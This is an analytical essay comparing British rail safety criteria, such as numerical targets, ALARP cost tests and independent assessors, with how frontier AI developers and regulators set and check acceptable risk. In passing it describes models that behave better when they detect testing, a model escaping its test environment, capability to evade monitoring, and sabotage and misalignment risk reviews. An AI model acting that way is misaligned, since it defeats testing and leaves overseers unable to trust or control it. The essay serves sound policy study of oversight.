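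The rate of failures from misuse depends on how hard people try to misuse the system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says this differs from aviation, where risk management deals mostly with unintentional failures. It adds that nuclear engineers can often use past component failure rates, whereas numerical estimates for AI often come from experts. Collman and colleagues point out that a defence covering 99% of possible attacks may succeed only 1% of the time against an opponent who looks for gaps.

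Loss of control raises a similar problem without a human attacker. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better for that reason, even a billion hours of testing will be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. More hours would make the failure rate measured in testing more precise, but the rate in real use could still be higher.

Rail combines its numerical target with a demanding development process to control these failures. An AI developer could copy this approach, but CENELEC found no generally recognised good practice for developing machine learning to the required standard.

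### A limit on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of numerical target, namely limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

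The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier that month. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

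Companies can calculate this measure without modelling terrorists or guessing at rare events, and they can compare results if they use the same text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they reveal the company's progress to competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out:

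- **Missing progress:** loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
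- **Gaming:** a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- **Wrong incentives:** companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater danger of unintended behaviour.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

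The first objection is the strongest one against a limit based on loss alone, because it rests on existing models. The gaming objection applies to almost any agreed measure, though loss may be especially easy to manipulate. Neither objection is a reason to stop publishing the figures.

Both proposals are for what Koessler and colleagues call capability thresholds. Neither a perplexity of eight nor a score of 149 comes with a probability of harm, so someone would still have to estimate how dangerous a model is at each level and decide how much danger to accept. The proposals could allow time for that work, however, because a company that stops at an agreed level does not need to know the exact risk beyond it.

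### The case for a number despite the uncertainty

A developer that releases a model without estimating the risk still accepts some risk. Collman and colleagues argue that it should state a figure, even if that figure is a guess, and revise it as understanding improves. They want the estimate to include dangers nobody has thought of and the chance that tests missed a dangerous ability. An honest estimate might then be "between 0.1% and 10%". This would be a poor basis for fine adjustments, but the public would learn much more from it than from "we have mitigated the identified risks".

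Numbers also make disagreements easier to resolve. If two experts both call a risk "significant", they may not notice that one means 0.1% and the other 10%. If they both enter their estimates into the same model, they might find that they agree about the laboratory work and differ only about how many people would attempt an attack. Researchers can then look for evidence on that point. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong. If a model implies that AI will increase cybercrime damage tenfold and the damage stays level, something in the model is wrong.

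A number may make a weak argument look scientific. The incentive to produce low estimates is strongest when a figure below the limit is enough for approval. A regulator could reduce this danger by treating an estimate clearly above the limit as a reason to stop, and an estimate below it only as permission to proceed to other tests. Righetti's comparison with the sample objective shows that even a rough model can give a reason to stop.

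Developers and regulators could also set numerical targets for events that come before a catastrophe. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that American nuclear operators must show that damage to a reactor's core is less likely than one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a large release of radioactivity less likely than one in a million. The gap between the two figures allows for barriers that contain the damage. A comparable pair for AI might limit how often a model escapes its test environment and, much more strictly, how often it then copies itself to computers that the developer does not control. A model has already escaped its test environment, so researchers could begin to check estimates of how often this happens against real cases.

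## Weighing further risk reduction against its cost

A company that only has to meet a numerical target can usually stop reducing risk once it gets there. Under the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The remaining risk therefore depends on which safety measures exist and how much they cost.

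### From a coal mine to the railways

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a court case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roofs and sides of such roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary by a legal advice charity, an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure. Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and had a defence only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two.

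The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made "so far as is reasonably practicable" part of the general duties of British employers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most workplaces, treats the phrase as equivalent to ALARP. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that HSE bases this reading on a civil personal injury case that predates the Act.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that a company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is not an ordinary balance of costs and benefits. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would obviously be disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

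Most companies never do this calculation. HSE expects them to follow recognised good practice, or to show that their alternative is at least as effective. It reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for high hazards, complex situations and new technology. On the railways, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) says a company that correctly applies at least one of the three European principles to every hazard, with suitable controls, should have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. But that procedure covers changes, and ALARP also applies to equipment already in use, where the question is whether to improve it.

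### Three bands of risk

The cost test applies to risks between two limits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major industrial hazards, traces this idea to a document on nuclear power stations. HSE later extended it to other industries in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, with these guideline figures:

| Band | A person's risk of death per year | What the company must do |
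|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk low; HSE does not usually ask for more |

The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them. The legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures applies even in the lowest band.

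### The value of preventing a fatality

To compare a risk with a cost, rail companies express both in money. They add up deaths and injuries, counting a major injury as a tenth of a death and a reportable minor injury as a two-hundredth. They then multiply the total by the value of preventing a fatality.

That value comes from research on what people would pay to reduce their own risk on the roads, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million and, on average, one fewer of them would die. The £2 million is the value of many small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person or accept in exchange for certain death.

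The official figure was £1.64 million in 2010 prices. About two-thirds of this was human costs, and nearly all the rest was lost economic output. RSSB, the rail safety body, updated the figure for its members in the 2025–26 financial year, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*.

### A £5 million safety scheme

ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis* (2016) works through a scheme that costs £5 million and prevents the equivalent of 0.6 deaths a year for ten years:

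1. Adding indirect tax raises the cost to £5.95 million. With the cost of finance added and future payments discounted, the total is £6.67 million.
2. The yearly benefit is 0.6 × £1.636 million, or £0.98 million.
3. Over ten years, with future benefits discounted at a lower rate than costs, the benefit is £9.04 million.

The benefit is about 1.4 times the cost, so ORR would expect the company to go ahead. The result is less obvious if the same scheme saves fewer lives. The table adds two such cases, on the assumption that a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit.

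| Deaths prevented per year | Benefit over ten years | Cost divided by benefit | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | £9.04 million | 0.7 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 0.2 | £3.01 million | 2.2 | Reject | Go ahead |
| 0.05 | £0.75 million | 8.9 | Reject | Reject |

No court has said what the factor should be. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), an independent review for ORR and the track owner Network Rail, reports that HSE's rules of thumb put the factor between 2, for low risks to the public, and 10, for high ones. Two British railways in the comparison used 3, and one energy operator used a scale from 1 to 100. ORR removed such factors from its own guidance in 2008 and left the choice to professional judgement.

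Arup found that, except for level crossings, Network Rail had no clear view of which factor to use. Even its formula for level crossings differed from the industry's. Suppose a measure costs £10 million, saves £4 million in maintenance and has safety benefits worth £2 million. Network Rail added the savings to the benefits, giving a ratio of 10/6, or 1.7. RSSB subtracts them from the cost, giving 6/2, or 3. With a factor of 2, the measure would pass under Network Rail's formula but fail under RSSB's. Network Rail has since introduced a tool that is closer to RSSB's method.

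Network Rail has used a new tool to respond to accident investigators, according to Godfrey and Hines (2026) in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*. It accepted recommendations on managing trees and other vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. It decided that modifying some existing train protection equipment was not reasonably practicable and would not have dealt with the poor wheel grip found in the investigation.

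### The decision against automatic train protection

The best-known British dispute about this test concerns automatic train protection (ATP), a computer system that prevents trains from passing red signals, speeding or hitting buffers. After the Clapham crash killed 35 people in 1988, the Hidden inquiry recommended ATP for the whole network.

British Rail tested the system and estimated in 1994 that fitting it everywhere would cost about £759 million over 20 years, according to Hansard (1996). The trade magazine StrategicRisk reports that British Rail expected it to save about 50 lives, at roughly £14 million each. The comparable value of a life was about £2 million on the railways and £700,000 on the roads.

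In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, announced that the government would not require ATP across the network. He told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent caused only about 3% of deaths and injuries, not counting trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, agreed that fitting ATP everywhere was not reasonably practicable and that other investments would probably save more lives for the money. But the government accepted that ATP might be justified on some routes (Hansard, 1997), and the Commission wanted it as standard on new high-speed lines.

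Two crashes followed on the main line west of London, killing seven people at Southall in September 1997 and 31 at Ladbroke Grove in October 1999. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* attributes both to trains that passed signals at danger.

By the second crash, the government had already chosen a cheaper alternative, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which automatically brakes trains at selected signals but protects against fewer situations than ATP. Ministers laid regulations for it before Parliament on 10 August 1999, eight weeks before Ladbroke Grove (Hansard, 2000). The transport department estimated that TPWS would cost £4.6 million to £6.5 million per life saved, against £17 million for full ATP (BBC News, 1999). HSE's assessment of TPWS valued a prevented death at £2.65 million (Hansard, 2002). The government therefore required a system that cost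 roughly twice the value of the lives it would save, but did not require full ATP, which cost more than six times that value.

Lord Cullen and John Uff, who led a joint inquiry after the crashes, found weaknesses in TPWS but wanted companies to finish installing it, as the companies planned to do in 2003. They also called for a law requiring full ATP by 2008 on all routes where trains exceed 160 km/h, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. The government did not adopt that timetable. Because TPWS would prevent many of the same accidents, the estimated cost of an accelerated upgrade had risen to £75 million per life saved. The upgrade might even have increased deaths if passengers had switched to the roads.

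### Whether the crashes proved the decision wrong

The two crashes killed 38 people, not far short of the 50 whom British Rail had expected ATP to save in total. This suggests that the estimate was too low, but only weakly, because accidents with many deaths are rare and irregular. A decision to install ATP might not have saved all 38 either. The express train at Southall already had ATP equipment from a trial, but it was switched off.

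The choice of disproportion factor mattered at least as much as the estimate of lives saved. The table shows how many lives a £750 million system would have had to save to pass, with each life valued at £2 million.

| Disproportion factor | Highest acceptable cost per life | Lives the system must save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 million | 375 |
| 3 | £6 million | 125 |
| 10 | £20 million | 38 |

With a factor of 3, the decision would have changed only if the true figure were about 2.5 times British Rail's estimate, while with a factor of 10, ATP would have passed on the original estimate. An official who considered signal accidents a high risk to the public could have defended either answer.

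The network-wide average also hid differences between routes. In 1995 an MP argued for fitting ATP to the busiest 30% of the network, which carried 80% of passenger miles (Hansard, 1995). If costs were proportional to network length and benefits to passenger miles, this would have cost £225 million and saved 40 lives, or £5.6 million per life, which is close to the figure for TPWS. The minister disputed the MP's figures, and real costs would not have been exactly proportional to length, but the example shows that a measure can fail the test as a whole even when a large part of it would pass.

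A measure can be too expensive for the number of lives it is likely to save even if it would have prevented a particular disaster, so the crashes do not discredit cost tests in general. They do show that the result of a cost test depends heavily on a few choices, none of which comes from accident data.

### The same calculation for extinction

Suppose an AI developer could take a measure that cuts the probability of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. Among eight billion people, that saves 800,000 expected lives. At an illustrative £2 million per life, the measure is worth:

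8 billion × 1/10,000 × £2 million = £1.6 trillion

A disproportion factor of 3 would raise the maximum justified cost to £4.8 trillion. Even without the factor, the maximum would be £1.6 trillion, or £200 for every person alive, which many people could not pay. The value of preventing a fatality reflects British incomes, so applying it worldwide is questionable. But even a value of £200,000 per life would justify spending £160 billion on the measure.

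The calculation can also be reversed to find how effective a measure must be to justify its cost. At £2 million per life and with no disproportion factor, the answers are:

| Cost of the measure | Expected lives it must save | Required cut in the probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 5 | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| £1 billion | 500 | 1 in 16 million |
| £100 billion | 50,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

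Estimates of the total risk from AI differ enormously, so nobody can measure a reduction as small as 1 in 16 million. Because the company has to prove that a measure is not worthwhile, a developer would have to spend £1 billion on a safeguard unless it could show that the safeguard reduced the risk by less than that amount. It could rarely show this, even for a safeguard that does nothing. HSE says that companies need not adopt every theoretical safeguard, but with these figures the cost test would exclude very few of them.

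Weighing risk reduction against cost is more useful for ranking measures. If a developer has £1 billion for safety and thinks that one measure reduces the risk ten times as much per pound as another, it should start with the more effective one. It does not need to know how much either measure reduces the risk in absolute terms.

The test gives clearer answers where developers can count errors. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from institutions including the Alan Turing Institute and HSE, compares ways of checking X-ray images of welds. Their model missed 2 of 64 cracks in a test set. The researchers combined such error rates with the cost of inspections, repairs and failures to compare a human inspector, the model alone, and a model that referred suspected serious defects to the inspector. If all the defects were cracks, the combined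 approach was cheapest overall when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. A developer estimating extinction risk lacks the test set, bounded loss and existing method for comparison that these researchers had.

### When the loss seems infinite

Feakins and colleagues argue that ALARP eases the problem of a catastrophe so severe that even a negligible probability seems unacceptable. They reason that the risk owner may deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

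Weighing risk reduction against its cost does not work if the severity is infinite. Any measure that reduces the probability at all would have an infinite benefit, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to take every available measure, including not deploying the system. ALARP can justify stopping further risk reduction only after someone has given the loss a finite value.

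The figure of £1.6 trillion counts only people alive today. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue for 10,000 years with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then also prevent a trillion future lives, and a 1 in 10,000 reduction in its probability would be worth another £200 trillion. Discounting those lives at 1% a year would reduce that to about £2 trillion. The choice between these figures depends on what people think they owe to future generations. Rail practice offers little help with it, because ORR, in its 2016 guidance, treated assessments covering 50 years or more with caution.

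Feakins and colleagues are right on the narrower point that, under ALARP, a developer has to look for the next worthwhile safeguard instead of debating whether any risk of extinction is acceptable. That search can reduce the risk even when people disagree about its size, but it does not show when the remaining risk is low enough.

### The cost test or the upper limit

Suppose a developer has added every safeguard it can find, and its model still has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing extinction. If the developer considers only ways of making the model safer, the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, because it has no more safeguards to add. But the risk is still unacceptable by HSE's criteria, because each person's risk is five times the upper limit for the public.

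The cost test could also rule out the model if withdrawing it counted as a safety measure. Suppose the remaining risk were 1 in 20,000 per year, below the upper limit. Withdrawal would save 400,000 expected lives a year, worth £800 billion. With a factor of 3, the developer could keep the model running only if withdrawal cost more than £2.4 trillion a year, far more than any AI company earns. But in rail, engineers normally use the test to choose safety measures for trains that will run anyway. If AI developers used it in the same way, only the upper limit could stop a deployment.

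HSE's upper limit, like MEM's, applies to each person's risk, so it would be a poor limit for extinction. It would allow an extinction probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times what MEM would allow. At the lower limit of 1 in a million per year, HSE would not usually ask for further action, although an extinction risk of that size means 8,000 expected deaths a year, enough to justify spending £16 billion annually to remove it. A regulator would therefore need a separate limit for extinction.

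### Benefits, competition and who bears the risk

In its 2016 guidance, ORR counted only costs that fall on the company responsible for the risk. A rail company could include lost revenue if a safety measure slowed its trains, but not the inconvenience to passengers. Applied to AI, this rule would let a developer count the sales it lost by delaying a model, but not patients' longer wait for a new medicine.

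Leaving out those benefits could mean ignoring lives the model would save. If a model would save a million lives a year by speeding up medical research, that would outweigh the 400,000 expected deaths in the example above. The disproportion factor would make no sense in that comparison, because its purpose is to favour lives over money, and here there are lives on both sides. But the medical benefit is a forecast by people who want to release the model, and a developer might get most of it from a safer or narrower system.

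Competition can affect this calculation by increasing the revenue a developer loses when it delays a release. Suppose a three-month delay for extra testing would cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 million. That reduction is worth £1.6 billion, or £4.8 billion with a factor of 3. The developer must do the tests if the delay costs it £1 billion in sales, but not if rivals are about to release similar models and the delay costs it £10 billion. The public would therefore get less protection in the more competitive market. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the same tests from every developer, so that none lost customers by doing them.

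The cost and the risk also fall on different people. A passenger who pays more for a safer train gets the benefit, but a developer that skips a safeguard keeps the savings while everyone else shares the danger, including people who will never use the model and have no say in its release. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* lists society's sense of equity and fairness among the reasons for controlling a risk, alongside the balance of safety and benefits. A sum of expected lives and pounds leaves out equity and fairness. Nobody could sue a developer after extinction, whereas the mine owner in Edwards could be sued after the accident.

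### Too strict and too lax

ALARP can be too strict for an immature technology, since it might require another expensive sensor on a driverless car that is already much safer than a human driver. It can also be too lax, because it requires only practicable measures, and engineers may not yet know any that would make a new system safe. The second problem is more serious for frontier AI, where developers have no reliable method for controlling some of the behaviour they worry about.

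One reply is that ALARP at least imposes a continuing duty to improve. A developer that meets a fixed target has no further obligation, but under ALARP it would have to reconsider a safeguard once its price fell from £50 million to £5 million, or once researchers found a better one. Such a duty is valuable in a field where the dangers and the methods change every few months.

HSE interprets the duty more narrowly than this reply suggests. It rejects as a fallacy the idea that companies must continually raise their standards, and it does not treat a measure as reasonably practicable just because a few companies have adopted it. Companies should periodically review new methods and adopt those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. They may also relax controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than they thought. For AI, a regulator would probably have to require a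 review before each major release and after any incident that revealed a new danger. A developer could still complete every review and have a model that is too dangerous to run.

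## Who sets the criterion and who checks the result

A developer that applies the British cost test to its own model decides which safeguards to consider, how much a life is worth and when a cost is grossly disproportionate. Rail companies also make many judgements about their own changes, but the law limits their choices and someone else has to check their work.

### Four roles in rail

| Who | What they decide | Limit on their power |
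|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | The three principles, the conditions for using them and some criteria, such as the design targets | They do not judge individual changes |
| Proposer | Which principle to use for each hazard, and whether to accept the change | It must have the work assessed and justify any disagreement with the assessor |
| Assessment body | Whether the proposer applied the procedure properly and reached sound results | It may not impose a principle, and its conclusions do not bind the proposer |
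| National safety authority | Whether to authorise a new vehicle or subsystem, where the law requires authorisation | It must show a substantial safety risk before it can demand more checks |

The proposer may be a train operator, a track owner, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. The European Commission also makes the proposer responsible for risks that its suppliers and subcontractors introduce. If the companies involved cannot agree on how to handle a shared hazard, the proposer has to find a solution.

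In the door example, the operator would appoint an assessment body as early as practical. The assessor has to understand the change thoroughly, then examine the safety and quality management processes and how the engineers applied them. The assessor's report must include the scope and limits of the assessment, recommendations, and any breaches of the regulation.

The operator does not have to follow the assessor's recommendations. If the assessor doubts that the independent check misses only one wrong-side error in 2,000, the operator could run more tests, or record why it disagrees and declare the risk acceptable anyway. The disagreement would stay on file and could count against the operator if the doors later opened on the wrong side.

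When a new train needs authorisation, the authority must accept a declaration backed by a valid assessment. Under the 2013 text, it may request further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This rule prevents authorities from repeating work out of caution, and it is reasonable where they know the technology and have accident records. It would be a poor rule for frontier AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence a regulator would need to demonstrate the risk.

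### In-house assessors and recognition abroad

The assessor may be a department, or even one employee, of the company making the change. It must meet ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, which covers competence and independence. It also needs experience of safety analysis, knowledge of the relevant parts of the railway and competence in safety and quality management.

A national accreditation body or a recognition body confirms that the assessor qualifies. Recognition generally lasts no more than five years, and the body that granted it must check periodically that the assessor still meets the criteria. If the assessor no longer does, that body must limit, suspend or withdraw the recognition. A national safety authority can also act as an assessor, but must keep this work demonstrably independent of its other functions.

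An in-house assessor knows the equipment and can easily join a project early. But it may have to criticise its own employer, so its independence depends partly on whether it fears losing its recognition as an assessor more than displeasing its managers. The European Commission relaxes some requirements if nobody abroad will need to recognise the result, but not those on competence, independence and impartiality.

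Mutual recognition lets an operator use an assessment from one country in another, but only if the operating conditions are the same and the criteria are equivalent. This saves the operator the cost of a second assessment, though any mistake in the first also carries over to the other country.

The need for equivalent criteria would be the main obstacle to mutual recognition for AI. If one country accepts a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per year and another accepts one in a million, a favourable assessment in the first country is of little use in the second.

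### Three company frameworks

Frontier AI developers act as both lawmaker and proposer, and often as assessor too. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that commitment. It separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

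Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. For the wider industry, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For biological weapons, for instance, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly", and it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is.

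| Framework | Who defines acceptable risk | Who decides | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company, which weighs risks against benefits | The company; under the 2025 version, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside reviewers for some Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company, which defines severe harm but sets no probability | Company leadership | An internal advisory group; the board can reverse decisions |
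| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company, which sets capability levels and judges whether a safety case is adequate | A corporate governance body | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that elects a majority of the company's board. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out.

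Anthropic also plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its reports once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate its research. But Anthropic decides when its models have reached that threshold. Rail has a similar weakness, since the proposer decides whether a change is significant enough to need an assessor.

### How specific the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each company's score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

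Under their benchmark, a company should state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then link measurable signs of danger to measurable safeguards. For example, if a model passes a certain biology test, its filter might have to block a certain share of dangerous requests. The company should use a risk model to show why blocking that share keeps the remaining risk below the stated maximum.

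Anthropic scored highest overall with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score a company would get if it copied the best practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
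| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. No company set a good example on risk tolerance for the others to copy, whereas a company with weak governance could improve a lot by copying its competitors.

Independent checks were also rare. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

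The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be more or less than what the companies actually do, and another team might have scored the same text differently. The criteria come from a framework that co-author Siméon Campos had already proposed with colleagues, so a company with a different but sound approach could score badly. The result on risk tolerance is more convincing than the overall ranking because any reader can check whether a framework contains a probability.

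### What the laws leave open

Each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk under Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the EU AI Code, and the AI Office can challenge the developer's justification. No American state has gone further.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a level of severity but not an acceptable probability. One developer could accept a 1% chance of such an incident per year and another a one-in-a-million chance, and both could comply if they described their approaches honestly.

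The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine also gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, since a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to keep a risk below one in a million.

New York came closer to setting a criterion. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Courts would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant, as British judges did with "reasonably practicable". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to the California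 law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

### An outside review of Anthropic's August report

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done the work most like a rail assessment. In Anthropic's trial of the idea, Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) published their assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, alongside one review by colleagues and another by METR. Google, Meta and OpenAI then joined Anthropic in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally.

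The review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much an outside check can achieve. It focused on whether AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research. One way to cross the company's threshold is for the pace of progress to double, so that models improve as much in one year as they previously would have in two. AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold improvement per year, so doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold (9²) improvement.

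In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

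A factor of 1.97 is below two, so the public statement was consistent with that indicator. But on the scale of Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 is a 76-fold improvement and a factor of two is an 81-fold one, and nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell them apart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate for October was about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. On the same scale, that range runs from a 17-fold to a 729-fold improvement.

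METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

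METR had disagreed with Anthropic before, finding in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk (METR, 2026). METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. As in rail, the reviewer could record an objection but could not compel the company to act on it.

### Access, redactions and independence

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, interviews with researchers and test scores for unreleased models, according to Brinsa. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

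Anthropic could also redact non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

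The redactions have a serious purpose, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the risk worse. But the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations. Under rail law, assessors do not have to publish their reports either, but accreditation or recognition shows others that they are competent and independent. AI evaluators have no equivalent status that a government could recognise.

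The terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under the terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication and may redact only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.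 METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. In September the company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than the rail rule, which requires an assessor for every significant change.

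Anthropic holds that evaluators should have no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR acknowledges that several developers have given it free access to models for its research, and it provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office. An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation for its next study has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, though neither fact shows bias. A regulator that takes advice from the same evaluator should know about that relationship.

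Access also matters because a safeguard may be documented but not work. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, for 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report and downgraded its own February verdict as a result. A reviewer who could inspect the systems might have found the gap, but one who only read a description of the filters would probably have missed it.

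### Whether developers or governments should decide

AI developers know their models best, and holding them responsible gives them a reason to look for hazards. Rail proposers have the same responsibility, but they do not set the criterion for an explicit risk estimate, and they usually earn little by being the first to run a riskier train. An AI developer may earn billions from an early release while most of the risk falls on other people.

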